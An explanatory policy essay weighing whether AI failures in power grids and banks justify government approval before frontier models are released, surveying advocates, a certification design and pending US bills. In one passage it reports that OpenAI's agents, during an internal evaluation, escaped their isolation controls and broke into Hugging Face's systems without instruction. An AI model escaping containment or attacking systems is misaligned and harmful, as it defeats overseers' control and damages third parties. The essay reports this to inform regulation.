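# Failures of AI in power grids and banks as a reason for government approval before release

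## How grids and banks depend on AI, and what approval before release means

Pre-deployment approval forbids developers to release an AI system until a public authority has approved it. Governments already apply similar rules to new medicines and nuclear reactors, and some researchers and former employees of AI companies want them for the most capable AI systems. One of their arguments is that when an AI system fails inside a power grid or a bank, the failure can spread to parts that were working. People who had no say in the system and no contract with its developer can then lose their heating or access to their wages. The developer and the utility or bank don't pay for most of that loss, so they have too little reason to prevent it, and advocates conclude that the state should check the system before release.

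The last step does not follow from the others alone, because the state could instead check the utility or the bank, or intervene only after release.

Officials class both industries as critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety or the economy. The usual American legal definition comes from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and is very loose. Mittelsteadt (2024), in *Critical Risks*, found casinos, hotels and vehicle paint inside the 16 official sectors. The argument for approval is about a much shorter list, with electricity and payments near the top.

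### The grid

The wires of a power grid store no electricity, so generators, batteries or imports have to supply whatever customers draw at the moment they draw it. The frequency of the alternating current, which is 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe, shows whether supply and demand are balanced. When demand exceeds supply, the spinning generators make up the difference from their momentum, which slows them down and lowers the frequency.

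In the United States, more than 60 balancing authorities, most of them utilities or regional grid operators, keep that number steady. The U.S. Department of Energy's *How it Works* describes their routine. A day ahead, they forecast demand from the weather, past consumption and people's habits, and decide which power plants will run each hour. On the day, they adjust output continuously, mostly through automatic control, and keep some plants running below capacity so that output can rise within ten minutes.

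If the reserves are not enough, the shortage can grow. Low frequency causes vibrations that can wreck equipment, so many generators disconnect automatically, which reduces supply, lowers the frequency further, and causes more generators to disconnect. This is a cascading failure, in which the loss of one part overloads or weakens others so that they fail in turn. Operators stop it by shedding load, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to keep the rest supplied. In February 2021, when extreme cold knocked out power plants in Texas, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, had utilities cut customers off in rotation over three days. The grid did not collapse, but the official death toll of the crisis, which Mittelsteadt cites, was 246. Weather caused that shortage, but the physics would be the same if a software error caused one.

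Grid operators and utilities use AI to make predictions and help with decisions. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes software that gives control-room staff recommendations in real time. Utilities also use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, according to Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, adds inspections, outage models and customer service. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the federal government is paying for more AI tools through the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, to manage grid operations and support operators as they work.

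Most of this AI advises a person, who then decides. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming essential to managing the American grid. They also expect it to displace staff gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in. But as recently as March 2024, Mittelsteadt wrote that power, water and pipeline systems did not use AI widely, and Wilden found that uneven results and poor records still hold utilities back. The grid does depend on AI for forecasting and planning, but its dependence on AI for direct control appears to be at an early stage.

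### Banks

To make payments on time, a bank relies on other institutions. Banks settle what their customers owe one another through shared networks called payment systems. A salary reaches an employee's bank only if that bank, the employer's bank and the link between them all work. If a payment fails to arrive, the receiving bank may have been counting on that money to pay someone else.

Banks also depend on short-term funding. Depositors can withdraw their money at any time, and other institutions lend to banks overnight or for a few weeks, but the mortgages and business loans that banks make are repaid over years. Even a sound bank could not repay everyone at once. The arrangement works as long as depositors and lenders expect each other to leave their money in the bank. Once they doubt this, each does best by withdrawing early, even those who think the bank is healthy, and their combined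 withdrawals can cause the failure they feared.

A cascading failure in banking fits the definition given for the grid. A bank that cannot pay leaves other banks short. It may sell assets in a hurry, which pushes down their price and weakens every bank that holds the same assets. Depositors at other banks become afraid. But the speed and path differ. A grid failure spreads through physical connections in seconds, whereas fear can spread between banks that have no dealings with each other. Central banks can also create money to lend in a rescue, while grid operators have no equivalent way to create power.

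A disturbance can spread from one bank to others without causing a cascade of failures. On November 16, 2026, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase caused trouble with accounts and transfers for customers of several large US banks. Bussewitz and Sweet (2026), in *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays for major US banks*, quote the bank's spokesman, who called the problem "not a systemic issue": other banks saw slow transactions only where JPMorgan was the other party.

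Pendleton and colleagues write that when an AI model fails at a bank, a customer might get a needless fraud alert, but when an AI-enabled control system fails at a utility, the power might go out. That contrast is fair for a single error, but it understates the risk at banks, where the harm depends on how many customers an error affects and what they conclude from it. A fraud filter that wrongly froze a million accounts when people were already nervous about the bank would be much more serious than a needless alert.

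### Four routes from AI to failure

AI could play a part in such failures by four routes, and a check before release would act differently on each.

The plainest route is operating failure, which is harm from an AI system that a grid operator or bank itself uses for control or advice. Suppose a model forecasts too little demand for a heat wave unlike any in its training data, and the operator starts too few plants. Somebody could have tested for that in advance. But a demand forecaster is usually narrow software, trained on one region's weather and consumption, and the proposed approval is for frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), an early case for state oversight of such models, deliberately excludes narrow models from its definition and suggests more targeted rules for them.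 Much of the AI that grid operators rely on now would therefore not need approval. Approval becomes relevant to operating failure as utilities and banks build frontier models into their operations.

Correlated action is harm from many AI systems doing the same thing at once, though each may work as designed. AI agents, for example, can take actions through software tools as well as answer questions. If hundreds of companies let agents manage their spare cash, a rumor about a bank could lead every agent to move its owner's deposits elsewhere within minutes. An examiner who tested one agent would find nothing wrong with it, because the danger depends on how many agents are in use and how similar they are, which nobody knows on the day of release. Mittelsteadt describes a related problem, in which a general-purpose model's security weaknesses can pass into each version that firms adapt for their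 own purposes. Here an approving agency would have an advantage over a bank supervisor, since it could look for the flaw once, in the original model, before firms adapted it.

In an AI-enabled attack, people or AI agents use AI to break into infrastructure and cause harm. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, gives the example of attackers who use AI to find and exploit software flaws and bring down an electricity grid within hours. Even before AI could help attackers much, Russian military intelligence compromised 22 Danish grid operators in May 2023, according to Mittelsteadt. The fear is that AI makes such attacks cheaper and lets less skilled people carry them out. Approval before release fits this route best, because the dangerous capability is in the model, and an agency can measure it without knowing anything about a particular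 utility.

Even there, a rule about release doesn't cover AI that a developer runs internally. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's own agents, during an internal security evaluation, got around the controls that isolated them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No one had told them to attack it. OpenAI was running the agents internally with reduced safeguards, so whether it had permission to release them made no difference.

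AI can also cause failures indirectly, without operating or attacking anything. The outages of November 2026 may be an example. In Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), security specialists linked the outages to hurried repairs. AI tools had found so many flaws that companies were installing fixes within hours, often without full testing. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also blamed security patching. It is hard to say what an approving agency should do about this. Holding back a model that is very good at finding flaws would give companies time to repair them in an orderly way, but anyone who found the flaws by other means could exploit them in the meantime.

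### Model, product and installation

Approving "an AI system" can mean approving a model, a product or an installation. The model is the trained system that a developer offers to all kinds of customers. A software company might use the model to make a product, such as an assistant that reads substation alarms and proposes which switches to throw. An installation is that product after a utility has connected it to its own data, decided what it may do and trained staff to work with it.

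The same AI assistant can be harmless at one utility and dangerous at another, depending on what the utility allows it to do. If it can only read alarms and write suggestions, an engineer can catch a bad suggestion before acting on it, but there is no such check if it can open circuit breakers without approval. Banks face the same choice when they decide how many accounts a fraud filter may freeze before an employee reviews the cases. The model's developer makes none of these decisions and may never learn of them.

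Approval before release is also difficult because an agency would have to decide before most of a model's applications existed. Anderljung and colleagues point out that developers often release models through channels not tied to any industry, and that other firms can then build them into many applications, possibly including safety-critical ones. The agency could test what the model can do and how often it errs, but it could not test the model in a control room that nobody had designed yet.

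Utilities also have gaps in their knowledge. One expert told Wilden that most of them could not establish afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done with it, or why. Moving the check from the developer to the utility would therefore not necessarily put it in better-informed hands, although a regulator can at least order a utility to keep the missing records. The main alternative to approval is point-of-use regulation, which binds the grid operator or bank using an AI system, whoever made the model. The two are compatible. OpenAI, for one, wants governments to require developers, companies that host models, companies that offer applications to the public, and users each to secure the systems they control.

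### What the government's role could be

"Oversight" can mean anything from a duty to notify the state to a state power to close the company. Notification is the mildest version, and New York requires it of utilities that use AI. In September 2026 the state's utility regulator ordered an audit of how gas, water and electric companies use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*), and utilities must report on that use twice a year (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). AI developers could have similar duties. Ortega would require them to report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it. Notification stops nothing by itself, but it lets a regulator ask about systems it might not otherwise know about.

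In voluntary pre-release testing, a developer lets a government body test a model before release. The body has no legal power to stop the release, and the developer can decline to take part or withdraw later.

Mandatory testing without a veto removes that choice. Every developer covered by the rule must submit its model but may release it whatever the result. Developers would still face pressure from publicity, if the results are public, and from the courts, where a company that released a model after a bad result would have a poor defense. Ortega's proposal is similar. Before release, the developer must write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model poses no unacceptable danger. The government agency's main powers apply later, when an incident weakens one of the claims in that case.

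Requiring approval for each release is the next step after mandatory testing, and it is a bigger change than it appears because a model is held back if the agency runs out of staff or time. Under mandatory testing, the model would be released anyway. Even if the tests and examiners are the same, a slow or undecided government hurts the public under mandatory testing, and the developer and its customers under approval. Much of the disagreement over approval is about which of those is worse.

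Licensing the developer is stronger still, since the company needs permission to be in the business at all and can lose it. Anderljung and colleagues consider licenses for releasing frontier models and possibly for developing them. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports a similar wish from OpenAI's former safety lead, who wants releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning." A license can set conditions on security and internal testing, so it could have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which a release rule would have missed. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government define levels of hazard and that independent examiners work inside the AI companies, much as federal examiners do at the largest banks.

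The order is only rough, because a license with lax conditions may restrict a company less than a strict mandatory test. A government can also use several of these powers together. Aviation authorities, for example, certify the airline and, separately, each type of aircraft.

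## The case for government approval before release

Supporters of pre-deployment approval have made their case in pieces, in Senate hearings, open letters and company proposals. Applied to grids and banks, the pieces fit together into five premises and a conclusion:

1. A failure in a grid or a banking system can cost more than the AI's developer could ever pay, so the threat of lawsuits deters too little.
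2. Most of that cost falls on people who never chose the product.
3. The failure can spread faster than people can intervene.
4. Many utilities and banks may install the same model, so one defect can strike all of them at once.
5. Once a developer has released a model, it may be impossible to recall.
6. So a public authority should examine each frontier model before release, and the developer should have to wait for its consent.

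### How well the premises hold

The threat of lawsuits may give a developer too little financial reason to prevent a failure that would cause more damage than the developer could pay for. In a hypothetical example, a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion failure, and its developer is worth $10 billion. Society's expected loss is $100 million a year. Because a court can't take more than the developer has, the developer's own expected loss is only $10 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. If p is the probability of the failure, L the loss and W the developer's wealth, society expects to lose p × L and the developer expects to lose p × min(L, W). The two are equal when W is at least as large as L, so the argument is stronger for a start-up than for Google.

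Some people would rather make lawsuits easier to win. *Who Should Regulate What?*, a post on the blog The Glittering Eye, proposes strict liability, under which victims would have to show that an AI company was involved and that they suffered harm, but not that the company was negligent. That would make more developers pay, but it couldn't make any of them pay more than they have. A reader of the blog pointed out that American courts generally don't award damages for purely financial losses in such cases. Someone who misses a rent payment because the bank is offline might get nothing, since they suffered no injury or property damage.

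It is hard to dispute that outsiders bear the harm when AI fails, but they also bear it when many other products fail. A household has no more say over its bank's payment software than over its bank's AI, and companies sell payment software without first seeking government approval.

Speed matters more on the power grid than in most places where AI could fail. A grid can collapse in seconds, before control room operators can respond, so its protections have to be in place beforehand. Government approval of an AI model before release would meet that requirement, but so do the relays that automatically cut off some customers when the frequency drops. A bank run is slower and usually leaves officials hours or days to respond.

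In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) warn that society may come to depend on a few model providers, and that a simultaneous failure at the major ones could bring down systems from banking to food distribution. Examining a model before release might reveal a flaw that would cause such a failure, but it would not help if the cause were a power cut at the provider's data centers.

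A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. GlobeSt's *A Roadmap for Regulating Generative AI* (2023) quotes Jason Matheny, then head of the research institute RAND, who warned that a model "stolen or leaked even once" might spread around the world. His example was LLaMA, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers. According to Anderljung and colleagues, users posted its weights on several websites within a week.

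But many of the most capable models run on their developers' own computers and customers reach them over the internet, so the developers can switch them off after release. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two models. Theft is also a problem for the case for approval before release, because thieves can take a model before its developer asks to release it. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that licensing deployment alone may be inadequate.

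Only the premises about speed and shared defects are specific to power grids and banks. The others would apply equally to a model that helped someone make a biological weapon.

The premises also apply to different kinds of failure. The difficulty of recall matters most in an AI-enabled attack, since a criminal with a copy of the weights will keep it. It matters much less in an operating failure, because a utility can disconnect an AI assistant it finds faulty. Shared defects matter most when utilities and banks run the model themselves. Few failures would involve all five premises, so the case for approval is weaker than the number of premises makes it seem.

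### Who has argued for approval

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons in 2023 for regulating models as well as the industries that use them. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, even after release, as users discover better ways to prompt a model or connect it to new tools. Developers can't reliably stop people from getting around safeguards. Models also spread through open release, imitation or theft. They argued that rules for a few safety-critical industries would miss much of the danger, because criminals and hostile governments are harder to regulate than companies in those industries.

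This is a good reason to regulate the developer if the concern is an attack. It is a weaker reason if the concern is that a utility's own AI will fail, because a regulator can identify the utility and regulate it directly.

The group considered licenses warranted only for the riskiest activities, where evidence suggested large-scale harm and other regulation looked inadequate. It worried that licensing the models of 2023 would burden developers out of proportion to the danger. The public may have been less hesitant. The paper mentions a January 2022 poll in which 52 percent supported a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approving certain AI systems, and a later survey that put support at 70 percent.

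At a hearing on May 16, 2023, a US senator asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, what rules he would make. Altman proposed a federal agency that would license AI projects above a set level of capability and could revoke a license, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* adds that he wanted to require testing before release. He gave a general reason, that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing.

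Altman's examples of what the safety standards should cover were models that can copy themselves and escape into the wild, which is a very different problem from a bad demand forecast. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, which quotes those examples, also argued that little work had been done on what such a licensing system would look like.

At the same hearing, Gary Marcus, a scientist and critic of the AI companies, said independent scientists should examine models before wide release, in something like a clinical trial. He called their access to the models "a vital first step" but did not say who should have the power to refuse a release.

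Matheny's reasons were about national security. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), he told a Senate committee in March 2023 that AI was outpacing government policy and that the expertise to assess it was concentrated in private companies. Anderljung and colleagues quote his call for "a licensing regime", under which the government could forbid the free sharing of tools above a certain size and capability and require guarantees of security before deployment. But if he was right about where the expertise is, an approving agency would have trouble hiring the people it needed.

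Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed in *Governing AI* (2023) that a new agency license the most capable general-purpose models. For AI that controls the electrical grid, water systems or city traffic, he proposed "safety brakes" like those on elevators and high-speed trains. The law would require the operators of these systems to build in the brakes, and the government would make sure that operators tested them regularly. The AI would also have to run in licensed data centers, which could apply the brakes if the operator did not. Kahn explains in *Microsoft* (2023) that the brakes would let people quickly regain control of a system.

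Smith repeated the request that September in written testimony to the Senate, listing safety brakes among the areas where federal regulation seemed particularly appropriate (Smith, 2023). Microsoft, one of the first large companies to ask for licensing, therefore proposed to protect the grid through a separate duty on the operator, which is point-of-use regulation, rather than rely on licensing the model. In the same week as Smith's blueprint, Google asked each industry's existing regulators to update their rules for AI, but did not call for a new agency.

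In 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It held back a general release and gave access to a small group of infrastructure providers so that they could strengthen their systems first. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* called this a relief but objected that no government could have stopped a general release. It proposed a government power to pause releases, which it compared to a stress test for banks, and named power grids and financial systems among the things at stake. The comparison is loose, because a bank that does badly in a stress test usually has to keep more capital but stays open, while a pause would block a model's release.

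On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested that future models with such abilities should be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) describes his concern as cyber risk to business and government networks. Hassett was discussing an order that the White House was "studying, possibly". Within two weeks, even officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

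A letter to President Trump from Humans First, a conservative group, prompted the Axios report. More than 60 people signed it, including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports that around three dozen of the signers were church leaders. The signers asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment.

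The signers believed that the most powerful AI systems could already help people break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets, or would soon be able to. They cited the control of nuclear materials and the certification of aircraft as precedents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. The dangers they named to infrastructure and markets came from people misusing AI, not from failures of a utility's or bank's own AI.

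Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more detailed proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, on June 10. He explains that he had not asked for this earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a law might have required pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He had instead supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices. Because of Mythos, he concluded that the risks had arrived. He now wanted the government to treat frontier models somewhat like airplanes, with mandatory tests by qualified outsiders and the power to block or reverse a release.

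Amodei would let the government block a model only for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's accompanying framework, mentions the energy grid under cyberattacks. Under his proposal, the government could not block a model merely because it forecast electricity demand badly or froze bank accounts by mistake.

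A power to block releases is also weaker than a requirement to wait for approval, because the developer can go ahead if the agency never reaches a decision. Anthropic wrote of authority to "block or deter" deployments, and said that policymakers could begin with a lighter touch. Even so, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* judged that the company's ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

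OpenAI now asks for less than Altman did in 2023. Its framework *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* would require an evaluation before release by CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out in its comments on the framework that CAISI could not block deployment. Developers could also release a model anyway if CAISI missed its deadline.

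### Rules after disasters

Governments have seldom regulated a technology firmly before it has hurt many people. Wilkinson and colleagues trace international norms on nuclear safety to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Basel III rules for banks, and the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 led countries to strengthen their cybersecurity authorities. The researchers expect AI to follow the same pattern, at least internationally. Because crises "have not reliably produced good governance", they want governments to draft, before a crisis, treaties and procedures for shutting down models.

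Advocates of approval think AI should be an exception. At the 2023 hearing, Marcus told the senators, "We acted too slowly with social media", and Senator Richard Blumenthal said they were meeting precisely to avoid a repeat. The strongest reason for an exception is that society can learn from a first disaster only if it survives the disaster and can still remove the cause. Society might not survive an engineered pandemic, and it would not be able to remove a model whose weights are public.

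A blackout or a frozen payment system is a weaker case for the exception. People could die, as they did in the 2021 Texas blackout, but engineers would restart the grid, investigators would look for the cause, and legislators could act on the findings. An advocate can fairly answer that the victims of the first blackout should not have to suffer so that everyone else can learn. But that is a reason to act early on any foreseeable danger, and it doesn't settle what the action should be.

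The AI industry has its own reason to fear a disaster. A 2025 article in Just Security warns that one large AI accident could cause a backlash like the one against nuclear power, with rules much harsher than those that might have prevented the accident. The article describes how public support for nuclear power fell after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. One statistical analysis linked that accident to a 72 percent decline in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl, countries were more than 90 percent less likely to build nuclear plants than before.

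Yet that article recommends "lightweight oversight": more government expertise, evaluations of the most advanced models, and a central system for reporting incidents. The nuclear example also doesn't clearly favor approval, since the reactor at Three Mile Island had a government license when it failed.

The two earlier disasters closest to this subject led to rules for the institutions at risk and to stronger public defenses. Basel III, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, binds banks, whatever products or software they use. After WannaCry, governments gave their cybersecurity agencies more power but did not make software companies seek permission for each release.

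The response to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was also modest. In a letter dated July 30, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Trump administration for an investigation with independent auditors and for a clear, rules-based process for assessing the risks of advanced AI.

### From a severe loss to this particular safeguard

If all five premises are true, lawsuits are not enough and somebody has to act before the harm occurs. But the premises don't yet show that an agency should decide which models developers may release, because each also supports a narrower measure. If developers can't pay for the damage, the government could require them to carry insurance. If failures spread too fast for people to stop, it could require utilities to install automatic safeguards. Bank supervisors could limit how many banks rely on one model, and a law could restrict the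 publication of dangerous weights without restricting hosted models.

An advocate of approval therefore has to show that examiners can find the relevant danger before release. The advocate also has to show that acting on it then would prevent more harm than the narrower measures would, after subtracting the benefits the public loses while approval delays useful models.

Some advocates of approval have themselves said that testing before release can miss problems, which makes the case for it harder to make. Altman (2023) wrote in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before release, but that it could not anticipate every abuse or failure. Anderljung and colleagues quote an earlier remark by Amodei that a developer has to deploy a model "to a million people" to discover some of what it can do. They also describe a user who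 found, years after GPT-3's release, that one odd string of letters made it malfunction. This may be why Amodei asks for a power to reverse releases as well as to block them. Reversing a release would help with some of the problems that tests missed, but only if somebody had noticed the problem and the developer could still withdraw the model.

Advocates could reply that if nobody can tell whether a model might black out a region, its developer should have to prove that it won't before releasing it. Hassett's comparison with the FDA suggests a similar standard. But a drug company can test a pill on patients with the disease it is meant to treat, while many uses of a general-purpose model don't exist yet when its developer wants to release it. Requiring proof would therefore either block every such model or come to mean only passing whatever tests are available.

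Anderljung and colleagues came closest to supplying the missing step when they supported licensing only if other regulation is inadequate. They gave a reason to think it is inadequate against attacks: utility and bank regulators have no authority over the attackers. An advocate would still have to explain why those regulators, who already supervise utilities and banks, could not regulate the AI that these companies run themselves.

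## How an approval regime would work: proposals and laws

Most supporters of approval have described the power they want the government to have, but not the procedure for using it. *Certified Safe* (2024), however, sets out a full procedure for approving frontier models, based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. A hypothetical agency within the Department of Energy, called the Federal AI Administration, would run it.

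### One design from start to finish

Before training a model, the developer tells the agency how much computation it plans to use. Normally, only models above 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) continue through the procedure. That threshold came from a 2023 executive order, and no model had reached it when the paper appeared. The agency could also require a smaller model with an unusual design to go through the procedure.

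For a larger model, a board of agency officials and independent experts decides whether training may start. The developer must describe the model's design, its training data, its planned uses and the security of the data centers. It must also forecast how capable the model will be at several points during training, with margins of error. If the model is far more capable than forecast, the board can pause training. The review starts before training partly to protect against theft.

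While the model trains, the agency and the developer write two documents. The agency leads on the certification basis, which lists every requirement the model must meet. The developer leads on a plan that names the tests for each requirement. In aviation, such requirements are exact. A twin-engine airplane that has climbed to 400 feet must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent, and its emergency lights must last ten minutes. The Airbus A380 had to meet 32 special conditions on top of the standard rules. *Certified Safe* recommends making requirements for AI as specific as possible, but it doesn't propose a list or give an equivalent of the climb rule for a model that might advise a grid operator.

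The developer then runs the tests itself. The agency watches some of them, repeats a sample that it need not disclose beforehand, and can add its own private tests. It has full access to the model, including the weights. If no single test can show whether a requirement is met, the developer submits a structured argument that combines several pieces of evidence.

The standard of proof for each requirement is "overwhelming confidence" that the model meets it. The board then judges the model as a whole. The paper gives no number for this confidence. Under the proposal, tests should seldom fail a good model or pass a bad one, which becomes harder to achieve as the list of requirements grows. Suppose there are 100 requirements, and each test wrongly fails a compliant model 1 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, a model that meets every requirement has a chance of 0.99^100, or about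 37 percent, of passing every test on the first attempt. The agency can allow retests, which also give a bad model more chances to pass, or shorten the list, which means examining fewer dangers.

A developer whose model fails can change the model and repeat many of the tests, or ask for permission to release it for narrower uses. The second option is more interesting for grids and banks. The agency's permit, called a model deployment card, states the conditions under which the developer may legally deploy the model. A card could let a model advise control-room staff but not open circuit breakers. But *Certified Safe* has the agency review only the model, not the products that other companies build with it. The agency would therefore set conditions for control rooms it never inspects, and a utility might buy the model through a software company two steps removed from the developer.

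After approval, the agency and the developer periodically test the model again with the newest techniques. The developer reports incidents and tells the agency when it plans to retrain the model against a newly found threat. Inspectors visit, and the agency can suspend or revoke the permit. The permit does not need regular renewal. Delays by the agency hold up the model, because no project can enter the next stage without the agency's consent.

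This design would cover AI that a developer uses internally. But it might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because it requires security evaluations in protected environments, like the one OpenAI's agents got out of.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a well-known history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful about copying older agencies. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they define approval regulation as a combination of minimum requirements for experiments and a government license that depends at least partly on the results. They see four places where frontier AI fits this badly:

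- It is hard to define the product. A drug is a fixed substance, but a model changes with each update and each new tool that someone connects to it.
- Regulators may be unable to list the possible harms, let alone estimate their probability.
- The risks can spread to people who never used the product.
- Many companies share in making and running the final system, so it is unclear whom the license should bind.

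All four apply to a grid. How many people lose power after an AI error depends on how heavily loaded the lines were at the time, which nobody could have learned from an experiment on the model. Carpenter and Ezell object to applying the FDA's procedure in a simple form, but they don't reject approval altogether. They recommend that governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods. *Certified Safe* cites them on the difficulty of listing every requirement, which its summary counts among the five main obstacles.

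### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of the proposals below. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce their bills.

Two of the bills would require approval in the full sense. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a licensing regime, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. They say it would in effect write into law the Trump administration's current approach, which grew out of a June 2026 executive order.

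The other is the Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538), from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would forbid AI that exceeds human abilities across most tasks and pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set rules, and companies would then need a charter from it (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). They would also have to submit plans before developing a model and get final approval before deploying it (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

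Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. After the Democrats won the November elections, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the bill was gaining support, though it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would back it.

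Other proposals would let the government stop a release without making every developer wait for permission. The most developed, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), began as part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published for comment in June. That draft would have barred states from regulating model development but not AI use, according to the Miami Herald, so New York could presumably have kept its rules for utilities. The House referred the separate bill to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised it. Hashim and colleagues say the new version would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, as would the MONITOR Act and a House draft called the SAFE AI Act.

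In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could block certain models and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September. Cruz described the risks as biological or nuclear, so the bill may not cover blackouts.

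The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to have advanced AI systems tested but not approved. Anyone who deployed such a system without taking part in an Energy Department testing program would be fined at least $1 million a day. To comply, a developer would have to take part and hand over the code, weights and data that the department requests. The bill doesn't let the department refuse a model because of a bad result. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system, possibly including licenses.

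The AI Kill Switch Act, described in Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous. The department would not have to predict a model's dangers before release, but this power has the same limits as the power to reverse releases that Amodei proposed.

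### Where the proposals differ

Several proposals would cover models based on the amount of computation used to train them. Computation is easy to measure, but it becomes a less accurate guide to a model's abilities every year because developers learn to train equally capable models with less of it. *Certified Safe* cites a 2023 model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) that outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the limit at 10^26 operations and lets the official in charge raise it but not lower it. Raising the limit would exempt developers of harmless models as computers get cheaper, but it would do nothing about a dangerous model that someone trained efficiently. The Sanders and Casar bill would give the secretary full authority to redefine which AI counts as advanced. None of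 these limits would cover a small program that forecasts electricity demand.

The bills also differ on who should do the testing. The FRONTIER Act would give the work to private organizations that the Commerce Department licenses and that can show they are independent of the AI industry. An organization would lose its license if models it had verified proved insufficiently safe, unless it had pointed out the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The reviews would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would cover each developer's safety practices and how it handles the risks it has found.

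Under the July text's standard of proof, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a small chance of helping someone cause a blackout could meet this standard if it was useful enough, but it might not meet the "overwhelming confidence" standard of *Certified Safe*.

In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organizations asked the government to set binding standards itself and called for mandatory independent audits of companies (ARI, 2026). They also asked for more examination of models before developers use them internally or release them to the public.

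*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, from November 2026, proposes hazard levels that would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Government agencies would model the levels on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, and would have six months to publish them. Examiners would already be inside the companies, so they would have less to discover at the end.

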